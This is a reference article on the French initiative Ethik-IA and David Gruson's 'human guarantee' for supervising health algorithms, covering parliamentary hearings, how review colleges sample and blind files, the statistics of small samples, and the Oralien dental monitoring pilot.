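# Ethik-IA and the human guarantee college: David Gruson's methods for human oversight of health algorithms

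## What Ethik-IA is and what it means by a human guarantee

Ethik-IA is a French initiative that designs methods for people to supervise algorithms in health care. David Gruson, a former hospital director, founded it in 2017, when programs that detect disease in medical images were beginning to move from research into clinics. Ethik-IA's central proposal, the "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*), is that doctors and hospitals should be allowed to use a medical algorithm only if people supervise it in an organised way while it is in use. French legislators took up the idea in the bioethics law of 2021, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar requirement for human oversight.

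Gruson came to the subject from health administration. He holds a doctorate in health law and started his career in the Paris public hospitals, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *David Gruson, 36 ans, futur délégué général de la FHF*. He advised the Prime Minister on health from 2010 to 2012, ran the university hospital of La Réunion from 2012 to 2016 and teaches at the health chair of Sciences Po in Paris, according to a short biography by the CCNE, France's national advisory committee on bioethics. In Ville de Paris' *L'IA et la santé* (2024), the transcript of a city hearing, he traces the human guarantee to a novel he wrote after a difficult suspected Ebola case in La Réunion in late 2014. The case had made him wonder whether an AI would have handled it better than the health ministry. In the novel, an AI produces a vaccine during an epidemic in Paris, and he needed someone to control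 the machine to make the plot credible.

Ethik-IA began as an informal group of health professionals and people who worked on health algorithms. It contributed to the public consultation on AI led by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani, whose mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 (Villani, 2018). It launched publicly in January 2018. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d'Ethik A* (2018) placed the group in the narrow space between total deregulation and excessive precaution. The group had no budget and wanted a foundation to pay for research on regulation.

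In February 2018 the group issued "five keys" for regulating AI and robots in health care. Gruson (2019), in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, gave the full text, which comes to this:

1. Information and consent. Patients learn beforehand that an AI device will play a part in their care, and the device never replaces their consent. Vulnerable patients get extra protection, for instance through a trusted person who helps them decide.
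2. Human guarantee. People regularly check the care options that the device proposes, some of them targeted and some picked at random. A patient or a professional can also ask for a second look by a human doctor, at a distance if necessary.
3. Graduated regulation. Rules on processing large sets of health data become stricter as the data become more sensitive.
4. Support for the professions. Professional ethics still apply to those who use the devices, and part of the efficiency gains pays for training and new jobs.
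5. Independent external supervision. An outside authority examines these arrangements, commissions regular studies of the effects of AI and supports research on regulation.

Gruson called the programme "positive regulation", by which he meant relying mainly on good-practice methods, with light legislation. He wanted only two changes to the law. It would require doctors to tell patients in advance about algorithmic help with a diagnosis, and it would state the principle of a human guarantee.

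### The argument of October 2018

On 23 October 2018, Gruson explained to deputies preparing the revision of the bioethics law why he wanted so little legislation. He arranged the ethical issues as a pyramid, in decreasing order of importance (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018).

He put the danger of too little innovation first. His main example was chronic kidney failure. The French payment model overvalued dialysis in large centres, three sessions a week, although home dialysis or a transplant often suits patients better. A simple comparison, area by area, of how common the disease is with how many patients get those alternatives would expose the problem. In his view, every additional rule therefore delayed the repair of harms that anyone could observe, while the ethical problems of AI existed only as "simple potentialities".

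The example is a good argument for using public-health data, but it does not support his conclusion that strict rules on diagnostic algorithms harm patients. By his own account, the problem was how France paid for dialysis, and fixing it required public-health data but no elaborate AI.

Gruson's next concern was that over-regulation would drive patients to foreign tools. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised its first algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Gruson imagined a patient whose doctor suspects the disease and suggests seeing an ophthalmologist. The patient instead asks for the photograph and emails it to the American company that makes the algorithm. French ethical rules would then not govern the diagnosis. Access would also depend on the patient's means, which he saw as a threat to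 the solidarity on which French social security rests.

The risks of the algorithm itself came only after that. A French clinic might, for example, use the same retinal reader. If the reader offers a conclusion with 99% certainty, drawn from hundreds of thousands of cases, the doctor is legally free to disagree but in practice may end up just pressing the button. The patient's consent can weaken in the same way. Gruson compared this with Netflix, whose suggestions he can always refuse but mostly follows.

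He also feared that the collective result would take priority over the individual case. He told the deputies that learning algorithms discard outlying data, and in medicine an outlier is a person. This description is imprecise, because training usually reduces error across a whole data set, and rare cases count for little in the total rather than being discarded. Either way, a patient with an unusual retina may get a wrong answer. His other example, a system that stops proposing a very expensive treatment to dying patients, involves a different mechanism, since somebody has to build cost into the program's objective.

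Gruson told the deputies that the CCNE had taken up this analysis. *Numérique & santé* (2018), a CCNE working-group report, does put insufficient use of digital tools first among its ethical issues, and it names delegated consent and the neglect of individual situations among the risks. But the report does not independently confirm the analysis, because Gruson led the working group with the computer scientist Claude Kirchner and the group drew on Ethik-IA's notes.

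He recommended restraint in changing the law because he thought existing liability rules already covered most damage. The one gap he saw was that an algorithm that keeps learning might come to differ so much from the version first sold that its producer could argue the risk was unforeseeable at the time of sale. He knew of no such case, and he preferred a European no-fault scheme to a French one. He also opposed creating a new regulator for algorithms because he thought even six months spent setting one up could do France irreparable damage. He considered an existing body a more natural choice for the external supervision in the five keys, and suggested the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), which assesses health products and issues good-practice guidance.

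### What the guarantee requires

Gruson gave his most exact definition at a second hearing, on 4 September 2019. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2019), he described a degree of human supervision at critical points in the process, because supervising every step would block innovation. Gruson (2022), in *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, added that professionals, patients and designers should identify those points together, upstream and downstream of the algorithm.

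For the algorithm that reads retinal photographs, the critical points might include the photographs it is trained on, the images too blurred to interpret, and the patients it classifies as healthy, since an ophthalmologist may never see them. Ethik-IA would give the periodic checks to a "human guarantee college", a panel of clinicians and patient representatives that re-examines a sample of cases. Gruson explained in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des cas d'usage très concrets en ophtalmologie, dermatologie, radiologie, aux urgences* that if the panel found the algorithm drifting, its producer would have to correct it.

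Gruson kept the principle general to leave people in the field some discretion. As a result, a hospital cannot tell from the definition alone whether it has chosen the right points for human oversight, or enough of them.

The guarantee is separate from technical control before sale, a distinction Gruson drew from his years of buying scanners for a hospital. A manufacturer must test its product, including the code, before it reaches the market and keep repeating the tests. Quality control covers the health data fed into the algorithm and, later, whether the algorithm stays medically effective and its users supervise it well enough. The maker of the retinal reader would show before sale that it finds retinopathy in test photographs. The hospital would then check that it still does so with the hospital's own cameras and patients.

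In 2024 Gruson told the Ville de Paris hearing that drift after sale was a greater risk than the original training data. Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national medical council, had told the Assemblée nationale in 2019 that an algorithm tested on American women may suit European women badly because their diets and past treatments differ. Such an algorithm would be wrong from its first day, so the training data is also a concern. Uzan wanted certification, and he doubted that most doctors could explain an algorithm to their patients.

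The human guarantee does not include publishing source code. Gruson rejected publication in 2018, arguing that a laboratory that spends millions of euros on a diagnostic program has little reason to give it away, that a less ethical operator could take the code, and that it is of no use to patients. These are fair objections to publication, but they don't apply to confidential inspection by a regulator, and Gruson himself expected technical control to extend to the code.

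Gruson was not troubled by the opacity of algorithms. He told the deputies in 2019 that he did not know how his car worked either, but he could tell when it wasn't working. The comparison is weak because a car that breaks down stops, whereas an algorithm that misses a lesion in a retinal image returns a normal-looking result, and the patient may learn of the error only when their sight begins to fail. This risk supports having humans re-examine results more than it supports indifference to how the program works.

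The guarantee does not always require a doctor to check every output. Paul Hatte, a Paris councillor, objected in 2024 that human verification cancels the benefit of AI when it can detect what a doctor cannot, such as the origin of a cancer from its metastases alone. Gruson agreed and said this was why he spoke of a human "guarantee" rather than "verification". The share of cases under review rises with the stakes. For an injury-imaging project in Ajaccio, he planned human review of a random 25% of cases, but he wanted specialists to recheck all mammograms.

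### Whether the ranking of risks still holds

The 2018 ranking compared harms from unused data, which Gruson could observe, with harms from AI, which he called potential. The comparison was bound to favour AI because hospitals had barely begun to use learning algorithms, so hardly any patient could have been harmed by them. Gruson told the deputies that he knew of no damage from pure machine learning, but at that stage the lack of victims was weak evidence of safety.

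Hospitals now use these tools widely. At the 2024 Ville de Paris hearing, Gruson described rapid growth since early 2023 and about ten mature uses of image recognition, including retinal screening. In a 2025 survey at the university hospital of Nancy, one professional in five used AI systems, according to the Espace de réflexion éthique Occitanie, a regional ethics body. Gruson put the reliability of image recognition at 94 to 96% and asked the councillors to consider the effect of a 5% error rate over 100,000 examinations, which would be 5,000 wrong diagnoses. In retinal screening, the harm depends largely on the type of error, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment while a missed retinopathy can lead to the loss of sight in an eye.

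Charles Gorintin, technical director of the health insurer Alan, replied that human accuracy is sometimes lower. Gruson added that few emergency departments could promise an immediate injury diagnosis with 95% reliability. Both points are reasonable, and they shift the question to how the tool's errors compare with the errors and delays of care without it. Researchers can measure both.

Gruson's language about delegation has also shifted. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin from about 2023, he said that professionals' loss of control and of decision arose "concretely" and needed to be addressed. Gènéthique's *IA en santé* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UMFLS, a union of independent doctors, attacked the British company Health Hero's model of medicine, in which, the union said, the patient becomes a line of code "and the doctor a signature". This is close to the button-pressing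 doctor of 2018. The union's protest does not establish how often doctors sign without thinking, but the worry now concerns an actual company. Some specialists also doubt that the human guarantee is the remedy. Jean-Emmanuel Bibault, an oncologist and expert in medical AI, called his first novel *La Garantie Humaine* and said in What's Up Doc's *« La garantie humaine n'est pas la solution »* (2026) that the guarantee "is not the solution".

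Gruson has nonetheless continued to argue against too little innovation. In *IA et santé*, Heard and Gruson (2024) complained that digital health policy since 2017 had largely neglected the use of AI for prevention and access to care. By then he also had better evidence than the dialysis example. He told the Paris councillors that AI had tripled the number of breast-screening slots in the rural department of Aveyron. That is a gain in access, though the number of slots does not measure how many cancers doctors found earlier.

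In July 2019 Gruson joined the Jouve group, later Luminess, which sells digital services to hospitals, and his 2022 article promoted the company's programme alongside the human guarantee. By 2024 Ethik-IA was building compliance protocols and had a contract with the public hospitals' training association. His ranking of the risks predates these interests, so they cannot explain its origin, but they are a reason to want the figures from someone else. Without a common measure of the two kinds of harm, ranking too little innovation as the greater risk is a policy judgement, and a less secure one than in 2018.

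The flight to foreign tools that Gruson predicted has partly happened, but through patients consulting general-purpose chatbots, a route he did not describe. Gènéthique's *Les dangers de l'application des conseils de l'IA en matière de santé* (2026) reports that the French medicines agency warned in November 2026 that AI health "advice" can be dangerous, at a time when some users dispute their doctor's diagnosis. HAS's leaflet for the public, *Intelligence artificielle en santé* (2026), cautions that some makers of generative AI fall outside European law and that convincing answers may be false. Gruson had blamed over-regulation in France for such a flight, yet he also told the deputies in 2018 that France could not compete with the makers of general-purpose AI because they were too far ahead. If he was right about that, lighter rules for a French tool that reads retinal images would have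 kept few patients away from chatbots.

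## How a human guarantee college reviews an algorithm

When a human guarantee college reviews an algorithm, clinicians read each file without seeing the algorithm's output and record their findings. The college then compares these with the algorithm's. Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the idea comes from the multidisciplinary meeting, at which French specialists agree on a patient's treatment. That meeting takes place before treatment, whereas the college reviews care that patients have already received.

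### Who sits on the college

Gruson presented his first design for the college to deputies in October 2018, according to Assemblée nationale records. Doctors, other care staff and patient representatives would form a college for one hospital or a whole area. Every two or three months, they would take twenty or thirty files in which an algorithm had made a diagnosis and get a second, human opinion on each, for a total of 80 to 180 files a year. They would use the results to judge the algorithm's diagnoses and the ethical risks Gruson had described.

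The supplier was not a member of the college in this design or in the one Gruson published in 2019, but it was by February 2023. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) lists the members as suppliers, users and patient representatives. In Ville de Paris' *Audition #7 L'IA et la santé* (2024), Gruson adds outside experts and expects the college to help design the human checks, from the algorithm's development through to its use.

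Suppliers are worth inviting because they can change the program, but they also have an interest in blaming disagreements on the reviewers. In the version that Ethik-IA built for the dental programme Oralien, four dentists with no ties to the maker review the files, while the maker takes part in discussing the results. The dentists' independence is limited, however, because the UFSBD, the dental-health association that appoints them, helped the maker develop Oralien's recommendation software, according to the UFSBD's conference proceedings, *Prévention bucco-dentaire et handicap, la e-santé un véritable atout !* (2022).

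Patient representatives can ask whether patients knew that an algorithm had read their retinal photographs and whether anyone explained the result, even though they cannot judge the photographs themselves. Heard and Gruson see the college as a new forum for "health democracy", the French term for giving patients a say in how the health system runs.

Gruson also distinguishes colleges on the designer side, which follow one product for its maker, as in the dental programme, from those on the user side, which a hospital sets up for the algorithms it uses. His example of the second kind was a planned college at the Saint-Joseph hospital in Paris covering emergency care, pharmacy and radiology. If a designer-side college reviews thirty files drawn from all of a product's customers, very few will come from any one hospital, so it could easily miss a fault caused by that hospital's camera. If a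 hospital's college divides thirty files equally among three departments, it has only ten for each.

### How the college chooses files

Gruson proposed two ways for the college to choose files. It can pick them at random or start from adverse events, which are incidents in which care harmed or could have harmed a patient. A random sample represents the algorithm's ordinary work, including errors that nobody has noticed. An adverse event leads the college to a case that probably went wrong, but only if someone noticed and reported it.

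How often the college meets depends on the algorithm and on what earlier reviews found. Gruson told the Paris councillors that a program that keeps learning needs more frequent checks than one that stays the same after sale. In the dental programme, the reviewers pick 30 files at random, and Heard and Gruson report that the reviews moved from every three months to every six because of the reviews' findings. If each review covers 30 files, the reviewers check 60 a year, fewer than under the 2018 design.

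The college can reasonably review an algorithm less often after good results if the program and its patients stay the same. A software update or a new type of camera would justify returning to the shorter interval, because the earlier results would no longer describe the algorithm in use.

### From the file to the correction

At the UFSBD conference, Gruson said that the organisers then place the files on a secure platform for health data and remove the traces of the AI, so that reviewers can work out what a human dentist would have concluded. For a retinal algorithm, the organisers would have to delete the score, any marks on the photograph and any sentence in the medical report that repeats the result. They would also have to hide the referral letter, because a reviewer who sees an urgent appointment with an ophthalmologist can guess what the algorithm found.

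The reviewers then fill in a grid of findings, which Ethik-IA drew up with the dental association. The grid makes their answers comparable with each other and with the algorithm's. For retinal photographs, the reviewers might record whether the image is readable, whether it shows diabetic retinopathy, how severe the disease is and how soon the patient should see a specialist.

When the college compares the two sets of answers, it can't tell from a disagreement alone which one is wrong. Benoît Perrier, then president of the UFSBD, said at the conference that dentists who meet a patient face to face sometimes recommend too much, and that the AI's recommendation can be the right one. He valued the college partly because it let dentists step back from their own habits. He may well be right about over-treatment, but a college that can attribute disagreements to human caution needs a way to check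 that explanation, such as a later examination of the patient, which would often settle the matter.

The reviewers and the algorithm can also agree and both be wrong. They normally work from the same images, so if a photograph leaves out the diseased part of the retina, both will classify the eye as healthy. Only an examination of the patient would expose that error.

The comparison is more useful if the college also records what the treating doctor decided. Suppose the algorithm misses a case of retinopathy that the blinded reviewer finds. The maker has a fault to correct whatever the doctor decided. If the doctor also found the retinopathy, human supervision worked, but if the doctor accepted the algorithm's wrong answer, the hospital has a training problem too. Gruson expected the review to lead to corrections by the maker and to show where professionals need more training or should change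 how they use the algorithm.

In his accounts of the method, Gruson sets no number of errors at which the maker must act or the hospital must stop using the product, so two colleges could see the same results and respond differently. Heard and Gruson observed in 2024 that human-control practices varied from place to place.

### Why reviewers should not see the algorithm's answer

Experiments on clinicians suggest that a college would miss many errors if it simply asked reviewers whether they agree with the algorithm, although this would save the work of removing the traces.

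*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The second group's average includes three cases without planted errors, so the loss on the other three was probably larger.

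An earlier experiment used images, which are closer to what most of these colleges review. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% and 20% correctly.

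Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so they don't show how many of these cases the clinicians would have got right unaided. College reviewers may also do better, because they have more time and know they are looking for errors. Even so, the effect on experienced radiologists is large enough to justify blinding. If reviewers who could see the algorithm's answer recognised only half the errors, an algorithm that was wrong in 2% of cases would appear to be wrong in 1%.

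### What 25 files can show

The figures in this part are this reference's own calculations. They assume that the college draws the files at random, that errors occur independently and that reviewers recognise every error.

If an algorithm is wrong in 2% of cases, the chance that all 25 files are correct is 0.98^25, or about 60%. The college therefore has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, their chance of catching at least one falls to about 22%.

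Finding no errors is weak evidence that an algorithm is safe. If the college reviews 25 files and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of 25 files would contain no errors. With 100 files and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, for example after a hospital changes its cameras. The higher figure is realistic, judging by Gruson's estimate of image recognition's reliability. The college has to decide how many errors should trigger an alarm.

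| Files reviewed | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm, rate still 2% | Chance of detecting the rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 or more | 40% | 79% |
| 25 | 2 or more | 9% | 45% |
| 100 | 5 or more | 5% | 72% |
| 200 | 8 or more | 5% | 92% |

With 25 files, no alarm threshold works well. If one error triggers the alarm, the college will often call in the maker when nothing has changed. If it waits for two errors, it will miss a tripling of the error rate more than half the time. With 100 files it can do much better, but at 60 files a year it would need 20 months to collect them, and the error rate might have risen only in the last few months.

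The college can learn far more about how an algorithm fails from files chosen after adverse events than from a random sample. Suppose the algorithm reads 10,000 photographs a year and gets 200 wrong, and staff report one error in ten. The college could then study 20 known errors, while a random sample of 25 files would contain half an error on average. It might learn, for instance, that most of the errors involve blurred images. But it could not work out the error rate from those 20 files, because staff would also report 20 errors if the algorithm made 600 and they noticed only one in thirty.

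The number of reports can still serve as a warning. If staff keep reporting the same share of errors, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% would increase reports from 20 to 60 a year. This works best for errors that are discovered quickly. A missed retinopathy may go unnoticed for years, while the ophthalmologist discovers a false alarm at the next appointment, so a college that relied on reports would mostly see false alarms.

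The first of Ethik-IA's suggested checks, the targeted one, can help here. Suppose that one patient in ten has retinopathy and that the algorithm misses a fifth of them, for an overall error rate of 2%. A random sample of 25 files would include only two or three patients with the disease. If the college instead drew 25 files of patients whom an ophthalmologist had found to have retinopathy, it would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one miss. The hospital would need independent examinations of some patients whom the algorithm had classified as healthy, because otherwise the missed cases would never enter the pool from which the college draws.

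### Help for a single patient

A college that meets every few months cannot help a patient who has to decide on treatment today. The second human opinion in the five keys is meant for that situation. Ethik-IA developed a telemedicine version of it with the French telemedicine society, in which a doctor who is with the patient receives a proposal from the algorithm and asks a more specialised doctor for a remote opinion. In his interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, Gruson gave the example of a general practitioner who doubts the conclusion of a specialised diagnostic algorithm.

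Gruson expected this service to grow because algorithms would eventually make most initial diagnoses. He also saw an export market for French medical expertise, with doctors in France checking algorithms' proposals for patients abroad. In their 2024 report, Heard and Gruson asked the state to support this form of telemedicine. One pilot they suggested is for breast screening in areas with few radiologists. A health professional on site would do the physical examination and ultrasound, the AI would produce an initial assessment of the images, and a remote mammography specialist would decide whether to confirm it. The existing second reading of every mammogram would continue.

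In the breast-screening pilot, a specialist checks every case. A second opinion given only on request depends on someone doubting the algorithm's answer, and the experiments on doctors suggest that they often don't doubt a wrong one. The algorithm's answer can also influence the second doctor. A hospital could reduce this influence by sending the specialist the images first and the algorithm's proposal only after the specialist has answered.

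The five keys suggest a trusted person for vulnerable patients. French law already recognizes this role as the *personne de confiance*, someone the patient chooses, often a relative, to support them in medical decisions. Gruson told the deputies in 2018 that the health system used this role too little, and that patient associations could sometimes take it on if their members received training.

An elderly man's doctor might recommend an eye treatment based on an algorithm's reading of a photograph. His daughter could ask whether an ophthalmologist has seen the photograph, what the alternatives are and what would happen if he waited. She could not tell whether the reading was correct, and a figure such as "99% certain" may impress her as much as him. Her role is to protect his consent, which she can do only if the doctor says that an algorithm was used.

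Gruson also suggested asking for consent in stages. An algorithm may quickly lay out several possible courses of treatment, so doctors could discuss them with the patient early, including some that never become necessary. This would give patients time to think, although a long list of hypothetical choices could confuse those the trusted person is there to help.

### Objections to the method

Small samples are the most obvious weakness, and the calculation above shows how serious it is. A defender of the college can reply that it was never meant to measure an error rate precisely. Gruson describes human guarantee as a form of quality and risk management, and for that purpose a single file can be enough to expose a fault that affects every patient photographed with a certain camera. This is a fair reason to read files closely, but it does not entitle a maker to present a clean review of 30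 files as proof that its product is safe. Colleges that use the same grid could pool their results to get a larger sample without any of them reviewing more files.

Reviewers also disagree with each other, which can make the algorithm's errors harder to detect. Suppose that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the algorithm's correct answers. In 100 files with a true error rate of 2%, the college would record about seven disagreements, only two of them real errors. If the error rate rose to 6%, it would record about eleven. That increase is much harder to notice than the rise from two to six that the college would see if its reviewers made no mistakes. The usual remedy is to have two people read each file separately and a third settle any differences. If the college also published how often its reviewers agreed, outsiders could judge how far to trust its findings.

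A more basic objection is that the college discovers harm after it has happened. In *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a master's thesis based on seven interviews with designers of AI tools and health professionals, Allouche (2021) concluded that the human guarantee was necessary but insufficient. It gave doctors and patients only partial protection and did not settle who was responsible for an error. Seven interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but the partial protection follows from the timing of the review. If a college meets in June to review an error made in April, it may spare future patients but can do little for a patient who has already been permanently harmed.

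Faster checks partly address this objection. At Saint-Joseph, emergency staff use an AI system to look for injuries on X-rays at night when no radiologist is present. Radiologists check the results one to two days later, Gruson told Ville de Paris, and a group of remote radiologists does the same for about ten other areas. A missed fracture can usually still be treated then. For a stroke, a check the next day would be too late, so a doctor has to review the algorithm's result before anyone acts on it.

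These reviews take clinicians' time, which hospitals are using AI to save. If four reviewers each read 30 files and spend ten minutes on each, one session takes 20 hours of their combined time. Heard and Gruson proposed funding the time doctors spend building methods of supervision, and including colleges among the quality indicators for hospitals and local practices. They also suggested spending about €300 million over two years on pilot care pathways with AI, which could include payment for the medical check itself.

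A college could also assign one reader to each file and add a second only when the first disagrees with the algorithm. The same 20 hours would then cover more than 100 files. However, the college would miss cases where the reader and the algorithm made the same mistake, so it would still need to give a second reader a few of the files on which they agreed.

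## What the pilot projects did and found

In 2018, before anyone had tried out a human guarantee college, Ethik-IA worked with the Institut Imagine, a centre for genetic diseases in Paris, on rules for a research project. The institute was using machine learning to look for the genetic causes of renal ciliopathies, a group of inherited kidney diseases. Its databases covered 500,000 young patients and five million medical reports, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. David Gruson* (2018). After six months, Ethik-IA and Imagine's teams had a draft set of good-practice norms for using AI on genomic data.

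The norms mostly concerned access to the data. Gruson told the deputies that data managers who were not clinicians could not use clinical data when applying AI to genetic research, which he called a real obstacle. Ethik-IA and Imagine proposed a restricted zone where such work could proceed under stronger computer security. The proposal applied the graduated regulation in the five keys, but it did not test whether people can supervise an algorithm's answers. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from a dental programme called Oralien.

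### How Oralien turns a scan into a recommendation

Oralien monitors the teeth and gums of people living in care homes or homes for disabled adults. The UFSBD created it with DentalMonitoring, a French company whose software lets orthodontists follow their patients remotely. The *Arrêté du 3 juin 2019* (Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé, 2019) authorised a trial in care homes for older people. According to the specification attached to the *Arrêté du 16 février 2024* (Ministère du Travail, de la Santé et des Solidarités, 2024), 85% of care-home residents need a dental consultation and 45% have not had one for five years.

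A trained carer places a retractor in the resident's mouth and films the teeth with a smartphone, following the app's instructions at each step. The carer also fills in a short questionnaire on topics such as pain. The phone sends everything to a secure server, where DentalMonitoring's software looks for more than 130 kinds of observation. A second program, which the company built with the UFSBD, combines these observations with the questionnaire answers to produce a recommendation.

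The home's nurses read the recommendation on a dashboard. It may be to change how they clean a resident's teeth or to book a dentist. At the UFSBD conference in October 2022, DentalMonitoring's Thomas Pellissard gave the example of a resident who chews poorly, where the instruction was to watch the resident's diet. Each resident has two scans a year, and staff can do an extra one if a resident is in pain.

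The specification describes the data as anonymised, but a UFSBD leaflet for families (2020) calls them pseudonymised. The leaflet must be right, because the home could not match a recommendation to a resident if the data were anonymised.

The software is only part of the programme. Staff have a day of training, half of it practical, and a UFSBD dentist visits every six months to discuss progress. The state pays the home an average of €102 per resident per year, and equipment accounts for at most 7% of the costs. Anne Abbé-Denizot, the UFSBD's vice-president, told the conference that Oralien could not be installed without the training. So if residents' teeth improve, it may be because trained carers brush them better, whatever the software contributes.

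### Two separate human checks

Dentists check Oralien's results at two stages. Under the specification, six dentists employed by DentalMonitoring check the software's analysis of each scan before the home receives anything. The college's reviewers, whom the UFSBD appoints, later read a random selection of old files without seeing what the software found.

If the software overlooks a resident's broken tooth, the company's dentists can correct the analysis the same day. But they see the software's answer, and the experiments on doctors and radiologists suggest that they will sometimes accept a wrong one. They also work for the company whose product they are checking. The college's reviewers avoid both problems, but they may not find the broken tooth until months later.

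Outside checks matter even more because Oralien's software and retractor carry the European CE mark as class I medical devices, the lowest risk class, for which makers generally certify their own products.

The specification requires a dentist to validate every record, but Gruson has since described the company's check differently. In the UFSBD's *XXVe Colloque national de santé publique* (2025), he explains that DentalMonitoring does a preliminary check, which may or may not trigger an alert to a dentist, and that the college examines whether the alert was valid. He was speaking at a round table and may have been simplifying. If he was being exact, a dentist looks only at scans that raise an alert, and nobody reviews the scans of a resident whose infection the software missed unless the college happens to draw that file.

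It is also unclear what the college compares its findings with. If it uses the recommendation sent to the home, it is judging the software and the company's dentists together, and good results could hide a poor algorithm that the dentists keep correcting. DentalMonitoring could show whether this is happening by publishing how often its dentists change the software's analysis.

### What the reviews found

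By October 2022 the college had completed five rounds of review. Heard and Gruson later gave the number of files as 30 a round, which makes about 150 in total. Gruson told the conference that the results were very reassuring about the system.

Gruson named one problem the reviews had raised, which involved questions about relining dentures with Visco-gel, a soft material dentists use to improve a denture's fit when the gum beneath it has changed shape. DentalMonitoring discussed the matter with the college and then took corrective action. Gruson called this a side issue and did not explain what the software had been getting wrong.

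The denture case is the best evidence so far that a college can work. Reviewers noticed a specific problem in a small number of files, and the maker responded. A loose denture matters for a frail person who already eats too little. Gruson did not report a later round, which could have shown whether the correction worked.

He also gave no agreement rate in 2022 or in 2025, when he said the AI was sometimes wrong but "very often" right. The word "reassuring" could describe three or fifteen disagreements in 150 files. A single rate would not be enough anyway, because a missed abscess is more dangerous than a needless trip to the dentist.

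Accounts differ on how often the college meets. Heard and Gruson wrote in 2024 that reviews had moved from every three months to every six. In October 2025 Gruson told the UFSBD's conference that the college met every quarter and was in its fourth year, after two years of preparation. Assuming every round covered 30 files, reviewers had read between 330 and 510 by then, depending on which account is right. If the UFSBD pooled and published the results, either total would support a much better estimate of the error rate than any single round.

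The other results, on residents' oral health, come from Didier Gadel, who manages homes for the disability association Aller plus haut. In 2022 he reported on two homes that had used Oralien for about four years. Oral hygiene and care had improved for around 30 of 34 residents in one home and 22 of 25 in the other. He also said many dental visits had become unnecessary, which spared some residents sedation beforehand. These results are encouraging, but he had no comparison group, and staff chose mainly residents with known needs. People who start with poor oral hygiene have more room to improve, with or without an algorithm.

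### A much smaller trial than planned

The UFSBD planned to run the care-home trial in 48 homes across three regions: Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, Occitanie and Pays de la Loire. It expected 2,758 residents to take part in the first year, 3,152 in the second and about 3,550 in the third. The order in the Journal officiel of 21 February 2024 contains the actual numbers.

| Year | Residents included | Residents' files closed | Fees paid by the state |
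|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 232 | 144 | €19,176 |
| 2021 | 782 | 178 | €48,960 |
| 2022 | 681 | 639 | €67,320 |
| 2023 | 714 | 593 | €66,657 |
| 2024, to 30 September (estimate) | 334 | 835 | €59,619 |

The payments match half the €102 fee for each inclusion and half for each closure, so an inclusion seems to mark the start of one paid year for one resident. Someone who stayed in the programme could therefore count more than once. The original plan's total of 9,504 likewise adds up three yearly counts for largely the same beds. On that basis, the trial reached 2,743 inclusions, or 29% of the plan.

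The ministry cut the budget from €1,231,534 to €418,041 and extended the trial to 30 September 2024. Most of the cut comes from the payment method rather than a judgement on the programme. The state pays homes a fee for each resident who takes part, so it spends less when few residents join.

Covid-19 explains part of the shortfall. Inclusions began in January 2020, stopped that March and resumed only in September 2021, according to the Ministère de la Santé's *Résumé du protocole d'évaluation de l'expérimentation Article 51 UFSBD*, so nearly all of the 782 inclusions in 2021 must have come in the last four months of the year. But enrolment still stayed near 700 in 2022 and 2023, when there was no such interruption.

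Gadel's experience suggests another reason. In his homes, staff sometimes forgot the scans, motivation faded and trained people left, so he arranged new training every two years. He considered it essential that one person in each home keep the programme going, in his case a nursing assistant. Care homes for older people may well have had the same difficulties. This is a problem for human supervision, because an algorithm can't analyse a scan that nobody has made, and a college that reviews completed scans won't learn about the missing ones.

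### The evaluation and what it covers

Oralien's care-home trial is part of Article 51, a French scheme that pays for new ways of organising care outside the usual funding rules. Every trial in the scheme has an external evaluation. Two national committees then propose what should happen next, and can propose stopping the project if the results are not convincing, according to the Ministère de la Santé's *Rapport au Parlement 2023 sur les expérimentations innovantes en santé* (2023).

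Oralien's evaluator, the consultancy IQVIA, has to find out whether the programme works in practice, how it changes the organisation of homes, whether residents' oral hygiene and care improve, what it costs and whether it could expand. The evaluators planned to interview residents and staff, observe some homes and analyse the data that the UFSBD collected from September 2021 onwards. Without a control group, they would have trouble telling whether any improvement in oral hygiene came from Oralien or from other changes in the homes, such as a new manager or more staff.

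IQVIA's final report was due in March 2024, a date set before the ministry extended the trial, and does not appear to be public. In April 2025 the UFSBD was still offering Oralien to care homes in its training catalogue. That October, Gruson told the UFSBD's conference that national extension of the programme was still an open question and that the partners were looking for ways to do it.

None of the questions in IQVIA's evaluation concerns the college. The data IQVIA receives include each scan's date, the questionnaire answers, the software's observations and the resulting instructions, but not the reviewers' findings. The evaluation could therefore show that Oralien is good for residents without showing whether the college catches the software's mistakes.

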